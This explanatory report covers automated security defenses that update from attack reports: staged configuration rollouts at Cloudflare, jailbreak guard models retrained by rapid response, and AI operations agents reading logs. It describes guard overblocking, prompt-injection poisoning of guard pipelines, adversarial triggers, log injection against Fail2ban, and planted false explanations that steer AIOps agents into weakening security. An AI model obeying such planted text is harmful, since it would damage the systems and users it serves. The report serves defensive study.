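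Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan the company published after the December outage, says that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". The company had required staged release for software but not for changes to configuration, the settings that control how the software behaves. Its 2019 promise had covered firewall rules, but the 2025 outages came from the bot-detection file and the switch for the test tool, which went out on the same sort of fast channel.

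Some rules may still be too urgent to delay, because an attack already under way can do more harm than a faulty rule. Weighing delay against spread requires a separate criterion.

### Staged rollout, automatic rollback and failing open

A staged rollout needs a signal for when to stop. Cloudflare's software release system requires each team to define which measurements count as success or failure, how quickly the release should widen, and what to do if it fails. The system checks the measurements at each step and automatically restores the previous version if they get worse. It can call in engineers but doesn't need to wait for them. The *Code Orange* plan extends this method to configuration.

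Monitoring during a release catches only the failures that someone has thought to measure. On Cloudflare's old proxy in November, pages loaded normally while every request got the wrong bot score, so a system that counted only error pages would have let the release continue. CrowdStrike's new process also looks for sudden increases in false detections, but it would probably still miss a rule that quarantines one company's invoices, or a poisoned model like the one in Kaspersky's test, which misbehaved only on a chosen date.

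The first group also has to resemble the rest. The December fault occurred only on the old proxy with a particular set of firewall rules, so a first group made up entirely of customers on the new proxy would not have revealed it.

Rollback works only if a machine can still receive the old version. Cloudflare's servers could, but many of CrowdStrike's customers had computers that crashed and could not restart properly. In 2007, a faulty update from the security company Symantec also crashed Windows machines. Swalwell told the hearing that Symantec responded by adding a mechanism that detects an error and automatically returns the operating system to a working state. The company also began releasing updates incrementally and moved code out of the kernel. Swalwell asked whether CrowdStrike had considered the Symantec incident when it designed its own process.

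Designers also have to decide what happens if a defense fails despite these measures. A system can fail closed, blocking traffic it cannot check, or fail open, letting that traffic through. In November, Cloudflare's new proxy in effect failed closed when a fault in an optional bot filter stopped people from reaching websites. The *Code Orange* plan says the proxy should have fallen back on safe default settings or let traffic pass with a passable score.

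Failing open is also risky, because real attacks get through while the defense is down and attackers gain a reason to try to break it. The better choice depends on what the defense protects. A website can usually tolerate extra bots for an hour. Cloudflare Access, which controls who may log in to companies' internal applications, also stopped working in November. Users without an existing session could not log in, but failing open would have let anyone into those applications.

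Where it can, Cloudflare now uses a third option called "fail stale", in which a server that receives a file it cannot read keeps using the last good one. With this approach, the bot filter would have used a list that was only minutes old. Keeping the old file works less well when the new one contains the first defense against a new attack, though the old file still blocks everything it blocked before.

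### How the changes fared in 2026

Cloudflare's work on its changes soon caused an incident that tested them. Many customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells the rest of the internet to send traffic for those addresses through its network. When customers wanted to remove addresses, Cloudflare's staff had to do it by hand. The company considered this risky and meant to replace the manual step with an automated task.

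On 20 February 2026, the task requested a list of address blocks awaiting deletion. A bug in the request made the system return every customer's blocks, and the task started deleting them all. About 1,100 of 4,306 blocks disappeared from the internet before an engineer stopped it (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). By their timeline, service took more than five hours to return fully, although they give the total as six hours and seven minutes.

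Although the task was not a security rule, it tested the same principles. Deleting the blocks one after another limited the damage to about a quarter of them, whereas an instant change could have removed them all. But nothing halted the task automatically when the first customers lost service, and it ran for 50 minutes until a person intervened. Engineers had reviewed and tested the code only for deletions that customers request, not for a task that acts on its own. *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, observed that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the incident. Tuber and Trumic promised a "circuit breaker" that stops changes when they happen too fast or too broadly.

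In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the program. Its completion notice, *Code Orange*, describes a new tool called Snapstone that bundles configuration changes into packages and releases them gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Snapstone can handle both a data file like November's and a control switch like December's. The company writes that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some may still do so.

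Cloudflare also set up backup ways for staff to get into 18 key services when its own login system is down, and more than 200 engineers practiced using them on 7 April. The lockouts of 2019 had recurred in 2025, so regular practice may matter as much as the new tools. AI programs now check every code change against a set of engineering rules and require extra human review when a change seems to break them. One rule bans the coding shortcut that let the oversized file cause a crash in November.

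Cloudflare claims that these rules would have stopped the November and December faults before release. That is plausible, since both involved recognizable coding mistakes, but the February fault occurred because two programs interpreted an empty setting differently. As of mid-August 2026, Cloudflare's public list of post-mortems showed no outage after the May announcement. This is weak evidence that the changes work, because the list also omits the February outage.

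## Jailbreak filters retrained from observed attacks

Many AI services protect their main model with a guard model, a separate classifier that screens users' requests, the model's answers, or both. When a jailbreak gets past the guard model, the provider can retrain the guard on it. Because the attack report is usually the jailbreak itself, this retraining can put the attacker's own words into the guard's training data. The updates that caused the Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages contained no text from an attacker.

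In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed retraining filters quickly from very few observed attacks. They argued that nobody had built a defense that resists every jailbreak, and noted that attackers had publicly broken one of the strongest within hours of its release. A provider should therefore expect some jailbreaks to succeed, watch for them, and block each one fast.

### How rapid response works

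The method starts after a jailbreak has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that a provider cannot carefully check every answer before the user sees it, because that would be slow or expensive, but can find harmful answers afterwards. The prompts that produced those answers are the attack reports.

Training on a handful of prompts would teach the guard little beyond those prompts, so a second language model writes variants of them, a step the researchers call proliferation. They had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, summarize how the observed jailbreak works and write new prompts in the same style that ask for other harmful things. It produced 1,000 variants for each attack strategy. The provider then retrains the guard on the observed jailbreaks, the variants and harmless prompts.

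The last step resets the guard's threshold. Suppose the guard gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above 0.5, which includes 20 out of 10,000 harmless prompts. After retraining, 60 of those harmless prompts score above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 might bring the number back to 20, but it would let through any jailbreak that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. The reset cancels out a general rise in scores, so the guard improves only if it learns to score jailbreaks higher than harmless prompts.

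Peng and colleagues compared retraining with four other ways to use the same examples:

| Method | What the system does with the jailbreaks and variants | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the guard model | Best against known strategies and against altered ones |
| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns that match the attacks | More than 15 times fewer successes for known strategies, but much weaker against altered ones |
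| Embedding | Trains a small classifier on numerical representations of the prompts | Also much weaker against altered strategies |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the guard the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt | Lost less ground against altered strategies |
| Defense prompt | Adds protective text to each user's prompt | Sometimes better against altered strategies than known ones |

The test used six published jailbreak strategies, such as putting a request into code or leading up to it over a long conversation. For each strategy, the researchers held back from the guard an altered version, such as one that used a different code. The guards protected three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

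After one example of each strategy, retraining the guard cut successful attacks by a factor of over 240 for known strategies and over 15 for altered ones. The text patterns worked well on known attacks and poorly on altered ones, as the early worm signatures had. Generating more variants of each example greatly improved the defense, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

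These results are strong for so few examples, but the researchers fixed the altered strategies in advance. Real attackers can probe the new guard and keep changing their prompts until something works. The retrained guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, but the increase may be larger in practice because its harmless training prompts and the test prompts both came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may have done well partly because it had adjusted to that collection.

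### How Anthropic and OpenAI use such loops

Peng worked at Anthropic, which had adopted the method by May 2025. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company gets attack reports by paying researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks that work across many questions, hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets, and running slower classifiers over past conversations.

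Anthropic tested rapid response on about 16,000 prompts from people it had asked to attack an earlier system. It sorted the prompts by date, trained a guard on variants of the first half and tested it on the second. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Testing on later attacks is more realistic than testing on a random sample, but the people who wrote them had no chance to adapt to the retrained guard.

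Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production could take days. Anthropic says it can often respond to a jailbreak within one to ten days, and that responding to attacks that expose a deeper weakness may take weeks or months. An afternoon of human review would therefore usually add little to the total delay.

In the same test, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, or about one more refusal for every 28 questions. A filter against biological weapons is especially likely to misjudge such questions, so the rate for ordinary users would be far lower. Biologists would face most of the wrongful refusals, though Anthropic exempts some users after vetting them. The company expected that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would reduce false positives.

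Anthropic chooses its response to a jailbreak based on how widely it has spread, how well it works, what a fix would cost and how the fix would affect legitimate users. The published, redacted report does not specify who makes that choice or whether anyone approves a new classifier before release.

In 2026, Anthropic was still updating its filters in response to particular jailbreaks. It brought back two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the filter blocks harmless prompts. IT Brief reported that Fable 5 also has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so it can block harmless prompts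 when the classifiers can't tell whether a request is safe. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that its safeguards were too broad.

People still judge at least some incoming reports. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for its review through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and has proposed a common scale for rating jailbreak severity.

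OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a "rapid response loop" that relies mainly on attacks the company finds itself. The loop protects Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages and click on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a language model to invent prompt injections against this agent. The attacking model tries each idea in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent to resist the attacks that succeeded, and it has sent one such version to all Atlas users. The training changes both the agent and any filters around it.

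Attack reports are harder to poison when OpenAI's own model invents the attacks, because outsiders cannot plant text in them. But OpenAI also emulates techniques that it observes real attackers using, to improve its defenses. An attacker has less control over the training data when a defender imitates the technique instead of copying the attacker's words, provided that the imitating system doesn't obey instructions in what it reads.

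OpenAI has run a slower loop with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to OpenAI, the institute's specialists looked for jailbreaks in prototype safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the specialists tested them again. The attack reports came from known experts, who had no reason to corrupt them.

### Sangfor's automated guard updates

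Sangfor, a security company based in Shenzhen, has automated most of this loop for a commercial guard model. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which has been the main source of the guard's updates since April 2026. Before then, Sangfor's staff found each new attack, labeled examples by hand, retrained the guard and inspected its failures, often several times over. They could handle three or four new threats a month.

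SESG deals with attacks that put a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese, and attacks that use ordinary wording but concern a harm the guard has never learned, such as help with gambling. Sangfor's security team collects new forms of attack from customers, its own tests, research papers and online forums. To find new harms, a program measures how different each conversation is from the guard's training data and groups the unusual ones. If a group reaches 30 conversations, the team decides whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in what people discuss, or noise.

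After confirming a threat, the team hands over a description and at least 30 examples. Three AI agents do the rest:

- The generation agent writes about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new form of attack, it works out rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to requests from Sangfor's own collection. Because it rewrites harmless requests too, the guard can learn that classical Chinese is not in itself a sign of an attack. For a new harm, the agent imitates the examples and adds harmless requests on the same subject, such as questions about how to discourage gambling.
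- The validation agent checks that each sample has the right label and sends faulty ones back. It then runs the current guard on the samples, keeps all those the guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and discards many of the easy ones. It normally keeps 50% to 70% of the batch.
- The routing agent retrains the guard and decides whether to release it, train it further or ask the generation agent for new data.

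People act at two points, confirming the threat at the start and taking over if the agents fail twice. Confirmation and preparation take the team about two hours, generation takes about five, validation three and training six, for a total of 16 hours. Two of the six rounds that the paper follows in detail needed an extra training stage and took 24 hours. Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the agents could not generate good data.

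Ming and colleagues compare the two hours of human work with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. They also plot the 40 to 90 hours as elapsed time, so the exact labor saving is unclear, though it must be large. These figures exclude the time needed to notice an attack and collect 30 examples, which may take longer than the retraining.

Some of the updates greatly reduced false positives. On a test set of role-play prompts, the original guard blocked 66.9% of harmless prompts, and the updated guard blocked 1.7%. On gambling prompts, the updated guard caught 98.9% of harmful prompts, up from 42.6%, while false positives fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. The test prompts came mostly from real traffic on these subjects, so the rates do not apply to Sangfor's traffic as a whole.

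The rule for releasing a new version is looser than these results suggest. The routing agent requires an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught, so with equal numbers of harmful and harmless test prompts, a guard that caught every attack could wrongly block about one harmless prompt in ten and still reach 95. The rule also lets the score on any earlier threat fall by up to five points per round, so repeated drops could undo much of an older defense. This did not happen over the six rounds. The score for classical Chinese was 96.7 when the guard first learned it and 96.2 five rounds later.

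If a round goes wrong, Sangfor can return to the previous version. SESG retrains from the original base model each time, on all the data it has kept, so nothing from a discarded round carries over to the next version. Ming and colleagues also mention that new threats must "clear release review" but don't describe the review, so people may be more involved than the two listed points suggest.

The designers kept the confirmation step at the start because they think it makes the loop "hard to poison", but they argue this without reporting a test of it. The reviewers see the 30 or so examples but may not see the thousands of samples that the agents generate from them. For new forms of attack, the design adds some protection against poisoning, because the examples determine only the rewriting rules and the requests come from Sangfor's collection. Examples of a new harm influence the training text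 more directly, because the generation agent imitates them.

### Guards that update without confirmation

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks and summaries of known strategies, and each answer with examples of harmful answers. The system adds new entries to these collections "without human intervention", and the entries change the guard's behavior without retraining.

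The entries in the collection of known jailbreaks come from three sources. The system searches for public jailbreak datasets, chooses among them partly by popularity, and copies out the prompts. It also finds new research papers and summarizes the attacks they describe. When the guard misses a jailbreak but catches the harmful answer, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for the collection.

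In one test, the system detected 3.3% of jailbreaks when it had no stored attacks and 80% after processing about 90 attack prompts on average. With its collections filled, it detected about 94% of jailbreaks against one of the protected models, compared with 72% for the best competing guard. It also let most harmless prompts through, but Chang and colleagues had a language model write those prompts, so they may be easier to recognize than real users' requests.

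Leaving out the confirmation exposes the guard to errors that Sangfor's design prevents. Popularity is weak evidence that a dataset's labels are right, and an attacker can publish a dataset and inflate its popularity. If the dataset listed harmless prompts as jailbreaks, the guard would start to block similar prompts from its own users. Antivirus companies had the same weakness when they copied one another's verdicts. The error could also arise without an attacker. If the guard wrongly flagged a harmless answer, the prompt behind it could be added to the known jailbreaks, and the guard would then block similar prompts from other users. A person who reviewed a few of the new entries each week would catch the obvious cases.

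Self-updating guards have an important advantage over fixed ones. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) ran an attack program that reworded its prompts after each refusal. It succeeded in 98% of attempts against an unprotected model, and a standard guard, Llama Guard 3, reduced this only to 97.9%. Their self-updating system reduced it to 17.8%. An AI judge reads each completed task, and if the agent has done something harmful, the system writes a general rule to prevent it next time. The judge is a separate copy of the same model that runs the agent, so the two may share blind spots.

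Le and colleagues note that unrestricted writing to such a memory gives attackers a lasting way in, because planted entries remain after the attacker has gone. Their system also merges related rules into broader ones, which helps it recognize new attacks. However, deleting the entry that started a bad rule may not remove the broader rule built from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair the later effects of a bad update. Restoring an old version of a retrained guard is simpler.

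Guards that store only attacks tend to refuse too many harmless requests as their memories grow. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing every attack with a harmless request that resembles it, so each entry shows both what to block and what to allow. On a test of tasks for AI agents, this guard refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, compared with 28% to 53% for other guards with growing memories. Its rate is still high, but each harmless task in the test closely resembled a harmful one. When the researchers poisoned the memory, the share of successful attacks changed by less than one percentage point.

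### Poisoning the guard with reported jailbreaks

Attackers can use rapid response against the provider's own users. In *Rapid Poison* (ICML, 2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues made guard models block harmless prompts chosen by the attacker.

The attacker in the study can get a few jailbreaks into the provider's pipeline and edit their text, as long as each one still works as an attack. The attacker cannot change the harmless training data or any label. Like the spammer in the dictionary attack on spam filters, this attacker sends material that the defender correctly labels as an attack.

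The pipeline is vulnerable at the step where a language model writes variants of the reported jailbreak, because the model can mistake text in the report for instructions. The attack uses prompt injection to make the model write harmless text instead of variants, and the pipeline then trains the guard to classify that text as a jailbreak. Testing whether the report contains a genuine jailbreak doesn't expose the attack, because the report does contain one.

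Huang and colleagues trained Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, on 6,000 samples. Half were harmless prompts from WildChat, and half were variants that Google's Gemini models wrote from 900 reported jailbreaks. Since each report produced about three variants, 18 poisoned reports (2% of the 900) were enough to poison 1% of the training samples.

Rapid response is effective because it multiplies the examples of each attack, but this also increases the attacker's influence on the filter. That influence could be much greater in the setting that Peng and colleagues tested, where a single example of a strategy led to 1,000 variants. One bad report can do more damage when a provider needs fewer reports to retrain its filter.

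At a 1% poisoning rate, the results were:

| Target of the attack | Harmless prompts blocked on target | Harmless prompts blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | Up to 23% in other formats |
| Prompts in JSON, a common data format | 100% | 8% or less in other formats |
| Plain text | 91% | 4% or less in other formats |
| Professional law | 98% | 4.7% on average across untargeted subjects, over attacks on five subjects |
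| Prompts that mention ChatGPT | 95% to 98% | 19% or less for prompts that mention its rival Claude |

Without poisoning, the guard blocked almost none of the format-test prompts. The attack's precision varied by subject. The poisoned guard blocked 47% of questions on high-school biology and 73% on machine learning, and the average over all five targeted subjects was 78%. The attack on econometrics also caused the guard to block questions on related subjects.

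The evidence is less consistent, and therefore weaker, for attacks on prompts in general than for attacks on narrow targets. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the guard blocked 39% to 50% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poisoning. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues report blocking rates of up to 88% for a broad range of harmless prompts at a poisoning rate of only 1%.

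An attacker might want a guard to block harmless prompts either broadly or narrowly. If it blocked half of all harmless prompts, the provider would have to withdraw it or raise its threshold, which would let more jailbreaks through. A narrow attack can make an AI service useless for one profession or stop it from discussing one company, and the provider is less likely to notice. This is similar to the focused attack on spam filters, which makes the filter block one message that the recipient expects.

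Resetting the threshold does not prevent the narrow attack. In the earlier example, the provider keeps the guard at 20 blocked prompts out of every 10,000 harmless ones. If the attacker targets a topic that accounts for ten of those 10,000, all ten get scores near 1 after poisoning. The provider raises the threshold until only 20 harmless prompts exceed it, and the ten on the attacker's topic are among them. The overall rate is unchanged, but the guard now refuses everyone who asks about that topic.

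Testing by subject would be much more effective. If a guard blocks 98% of law questions, ten harmless law questions will almost certainly reveal the problem. A provider could prepare ten harmless prompts for each of several hundred subjects, formats and well-known names, and compare the new guard with the old one on every group. The provider would not need to suspect a particular attack. But no list can cover every target, and an attacker could choose a small company or an unusual format that the provider left out.

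Huang and colleagues also produced the opposite error. At the same 1% poisoning rate, poisoned guards let through up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a feature the attacker chose.

### Countermeasures and the response to the study

In one of the two defenses the researchers tried, a separate language model inspected each reported jailbreak before the pipeline used it. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The miss rate reached 24% for the best-disguised type of poisoned report.

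An inspection that misses 10.3% of poisoned reports would let through about two of the 18 used in the main experiments. An attacker would need to submit about 175 to get 18 through. That is an obstacle if each report comes from a known researcher, but less of one if reports come from anonymous accounts. A sudden rise in rejected reports would also alert the provider. Cleaning poisoned reports after detection worked badly, removing everything in 35% of cases and leaving traces of the attack in 56%.

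The other defense replaced the model that writes the variants with one that Meta researchers had trained to ignore instructions in the material it reads. In the test on professional law, the guard went from blocking 98% of harmless questions to blocking 0%. This defense worked much better because it removes the means of attack. Huang and colleagues caution that they used fixed, hand-written attacks, and that other researchers have already defeated the same model with attacks that adapt to it. They also expect a specialized model to write worse variants than the strongest general models, which would weaken the guard.

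From these results they conclude that a rapid-response system cannot adapt fast, serve harmless users well and resist poisoning all at once. The experiments show a serious conflict between these goals, but they don't prove that it is unavoidable. The pipeline in the study judged whether each report was a real jailbreak, but the damage came from the variants, which a provider can check too. SESG's validation agent, for example, examines whether each sample labeled harmful really is harmful, and a harmless law question should fail that check. Nobody has reported testing SESG against this attack, and its validation agent also reads text that an attacker may have influenced. But such an automatic check adds hours rather than days to an update.

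A person could make the same check by reading a sample. If 60 of the 3,000 variants are poisoned, and those 60 are plainly harmless questions on one subject, someone who reads 200 variants at random would find four of them on average and have about a 2% chance of finding none. Reading the original reports would be less reliable, because jailbreaks are often long and strange even when nobody has poisoned them.

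Before publishing, Huang and colleagues disclosed their findings to those they thought the attack might directly affect, and received approval to publish. They do not say whether any provider changed its system as a result. Huang is affiliated with Anthropic, and the team names Anthropic's safeguards as a deployed example of rapid response. However, they tested the published method with open guard models, not Anthropic's production system. The study therefore shows that the design is vulnerable, but not how much protection a provider's own screening and release tests would add.

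### Setting off a guard on purpose

Attackers can also make a guard block harmless requests without retraining it. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) found short texts that act as adversarial triggers, making guard models treat almost any request as unsafe. One harmless-looking text of about 30 characters caused Llama Guard 3 to block more than 97% of users' requests.

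The attacker has to get the text into other people's requests. In the main scenario, they alter the template that a user's software adds to every prompt, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the software or offering a malicious template for download. Someone with that much access could often do worse, such as stealing the user's data or stopping the program. Zhang and colleagues reply that blocked requests attract less suspicion than a crash, because the AI service just seems to the user to have become overcautious.

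The strongest version of the attack also requires access to the guard's internal parameters, which anyone can download for Llama Guard. Companies such as Anthropic keep their guards private, so an attacker would have to find a text that triggers the guard by trial and error. A public guard is a greater risk because many services may run it, and a text that triggers it on one service is likely to trigger it on others.

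In another scenario, the attacker fine-tunes the protected model itself. After Zhang and colleagues trained a ChatGPT model on 20 poisoned examples, it refused 78% of harmless requests. Few outsiders can do this to a provider's main model, but a company that fine-tunes a model on someone else's data could cause the same problem in its own version. Developers usually test whether a guard lets attacks through, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they should also test how easily someone can make it block harmless requests.

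## Automatic responses driven by logs and bug reports

A poisoned guard model refuses requests it should answer. Other automated defenses respond to an attack report by blocking an address, reconfiguring a server or running commands on the defender's own systems. The report is often a log line or a bug tracker entry, and strangers write part of the text in both.

### Tools that ban addresses

Many servers that allow remote login use a program such as Fail2ban, DenyHosts or BlockHosts to stop password guessing. The server records each failed login in a log. The program reads the log, counts the failures from each internet address and blocks any address that fails too often. Nobody approves the ban. A log entry might look like this:

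```
Login failed for anna from 192.0.2.7
```

The server gets the address in each log entry from the network connection, but the visitor types the name. A visitor can therefore enter a "name" that imitates the end of a log entry and contains someone else's address. If the program picks out that address instead of the real one, it bans a person who never tried to log in.

Attackers can also forge the source address, because the sender of an internet packet fills it in. Forging rarely works against a login, since the server's replies go to the forged address and the attacker can't complete the connection. A false log entry avoids this problem, because the attacker uses a genuine connection and only the text is false. Forging an address works better against a detector that reacts to single packets. By 1998, according to *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, most commercial intrusion detectors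 could take countermeasures automatically, such as cutting connections or changing a router's filters.

In 2007, Daniel Cid's *Log injection* showed that an outsider could make Fail2ban, DenyHosts and BlockHosts ban addresses the outsider chose. DenyHosts, which had more than 6,000 users, would even accept a word that meant "every address", which made the server refuse all remote logins. Cid had written a rival log analysis tool, but the developers of Fail2ban and BlockHosts confirmed the problem by patching it. DenyHosts had no official patch when Cid published, although adding one character to its pattern would have fixed the flaw.

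The security researcher Tavis Ormandy replied that these attacks were not new and that such tools were "fundamentally flawed". Cid answered in *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts* (2007) that Fail2ban and DenyHosts already had patches for the user name attack, and that the new attack used a different log message.

Later events gave Ormandy's pessimism some support. In 2009, LWN's *fail2ban* reported the same kind of fault in Fail2ban's filter for a file-transfer server, where the false address came from a crafted host name. In June 2013, Danen's *CVE-2013-2178 fail2ban* recorded it in the filter for the Apache web server. A visitor could request a URL containing text that resembled an error message, and Fail2ban would ban whichever IP address the text named. This worked because the filter's pattern could match anywhere in the log line, including the part the visitor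 had written. Version 0.8.10 fixed the fault, and the Linux distributor Fedora was shipping it within 16 days of the report. Seven months later, Allar's *Fail2ban postfix and cyrus-imap filters contain denial-of-service vulnerabilities* (2014) described the fault in two mail filters.

To prevent this, Fail2Ban's *Developing Filters* tells developers to tie the address to text that the application writes, so that no visitor can supply everything the pattern needs. In the example above, the pattern would have to start at the beginning of the line, allow any characters in the name, and take the address only from the end of the line, where the server always puts it. A pattern that assumes names contain no spaces would fail, because a visitor can type a space. It also tells developers to try to insert an address into the log themselves and to keep each attempt as a permanent test.

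Some logs are too ambiguous for any pattern to parse reliably. For example, a program might write "client X: authentication failed", where X is sometimes an address and sometimes a user name. If a visitor chooses an address as a user name, the two kinds of message look identical. Fail2Ban's only advice for this case is to get the application changed.

Other safeguards help even when the pattern is wrong. The 2013 fault did not affect addresses on Fail2ban's list of addresses never to ban, according to CXSecurity's *Fail2ban 0.8.9, Denial of Service (Apache rules only)* (2013). An administrator can add the office and important customers to this list and limit how long bans last. Neither measure helps much when many people share one address, as customers of a mobile network often do, because one of them can get all the others banned by failing to log in, without forging anything.

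### Flooding the alarm

When an intrusion detector only raises alarms, people decide how to respond, but an attacker can overload them with false alarms. Coretez Giovanni wrote a tool called Stick to do this, and describes its target in *Fun with Packets* as "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) explain that Stick and a similar tool, Snot, generated matching traffic directly from the signatures of the detector Snort. Anyone who can read a detector's signatures can set off its alarms at will.

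Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, called the deliberate creation of false alarms "squealing". They tested it on Snort and argued that it would work against any detector.

Suppose a security team can examine 200 alarms a day and normally gets 150, so it examines them all. If an attacker adds 19,850 false alarms, the total rises to 20,000 and the team can examine only 1% of them. If the attacker breaks in during the flood, the team has about a 1% chance of examining the alarm this triggers, unless it stands out in some way.

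Internet Security Systems, whose RealSecure detector was one of the targets, said that Stick sent its fake attacks from random addresses, according to a March 2001 article on the Information Security News mailing list. The company released two fixes. The article also included advice that a detector should check whether the events before and after an apparent attack confirm it. For instance, a packet marked as part of a connection that nobody opened need not trigger an alarm. This check filters out crude floods, but an attacker can still get past it by opening real connections, which takes more time and bandwidth.

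Automatic banning would not solve the problem either, because a flood from random addresses would get thousands of them banned, including some that belong to customers.

### AI agents that diagnose faults

AI agents can read far more alarms than people can, so companies now use them to find out why a system is failing and what to do about it. The industry calls this AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. The agent starts when an alarm fires, when someone files a ticket, or on a schedule. It searches logs, measurements and records of how requests moved through the system, then submits a diagnosis and a remedy. Schneier notes in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* that some products carry out the remedy themselves and others suggest it to a person.

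*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, published in August 2025 by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, showed that outsiders can choose the fix an AI operations agent applies. The attacker can use only the public side of a website and knows nothing about the agent, its model or what the site records. The attacker sends requests that fail, and the input contains a false explanation of the errors and a harmful way to fix them. Well-designed software logs errors together with the input that caused them, so this text can reach the agent through the logs. The same errors can trigger the alarm that starts the agent.

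The planted text differs a little from ordinary prompt injection because it contains no instructions for the agent. It looks like evidence about the fault and suggests a quick answer to the question the agent is working on.

The team tested the attack on three applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that imitates real online services: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site. It used two kinds of agent, each running on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and three harmful remedies. These were adding a software source that the attacker controls, going back to a version with a known security flaw, and weakening a security setting. That makes 36 combinations, and the team ran each five times, for 180 trials. A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's remedy, and the attack succeeded 90% of the time:

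| Part of the set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking site | 82% |
| Agents running on GPT-4o | 96% |
| Agents running on GPT-4.1 | 84% |

The hotel site was harder to attack because it recorded only the web addresses visitors requested, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the planted text. A language model judged whether each remedy matched, and Pasquini and colleagues found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. In another test, the agent ran on a schedule without an alarm, and the attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs.

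Ordinary prompt injections did much worse. The team planted ten stock versions, which tell the model to ignore its instructions or pretend to be someone else, and tried each three times against the set-up that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in more than half of the runs the agent recognized the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures.

Detectors trained on prompt injection had the opposite weakness. All three avoided false positives, but Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the false explanations, and DataSentinel caught 15%. A sentence that blames an outdated server for some errors is normal in a log, so a detector can't easily recognize it as an attack unless it knows that the sentence came from a visitor.

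Both models are old, and the newer one resisted more often, so current models may do better. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, independent of the others, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

### A filter that removes visitors' text

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, a defense that doesn't need to recognize an attack. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends the application the same kinds of failing requests an attacker would use, with a harmless marker word in place of the attacker's text. If the marker appears in part of the monitoring data, strangers can write there. A language model then writes a template for each kind of entry to separate the stranger's text from the rest.

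When the agent later asks for monitoring data, the filter replaces any text typed by a visitor with a label. For example, "User [visitor's text] is not registered" becomes "User#12 is not registered". The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect that one user caused 50 errors. Human operators can still access the original data.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. None of the attacks succeeded with the filter in place. Nobody had to decide which texts were suspicious, and rewording an attack would not help it get past the filter.

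The filter could make the agent worse at its job, and the evidence on this is thinner. The team ran an agent three times on each of 12 ordinary repair tasks, both with and without the filter. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 of 36 with it. Five of the tasks were too hard for the agent either way, so only 21 of the 36 runs in each condition could have shown a difference. The tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database user, and visitors' text contains no clue to either. A fault that only unusual input triggers, such as a name with a character that crashes the program, would be harder to find if the filter hid the name.

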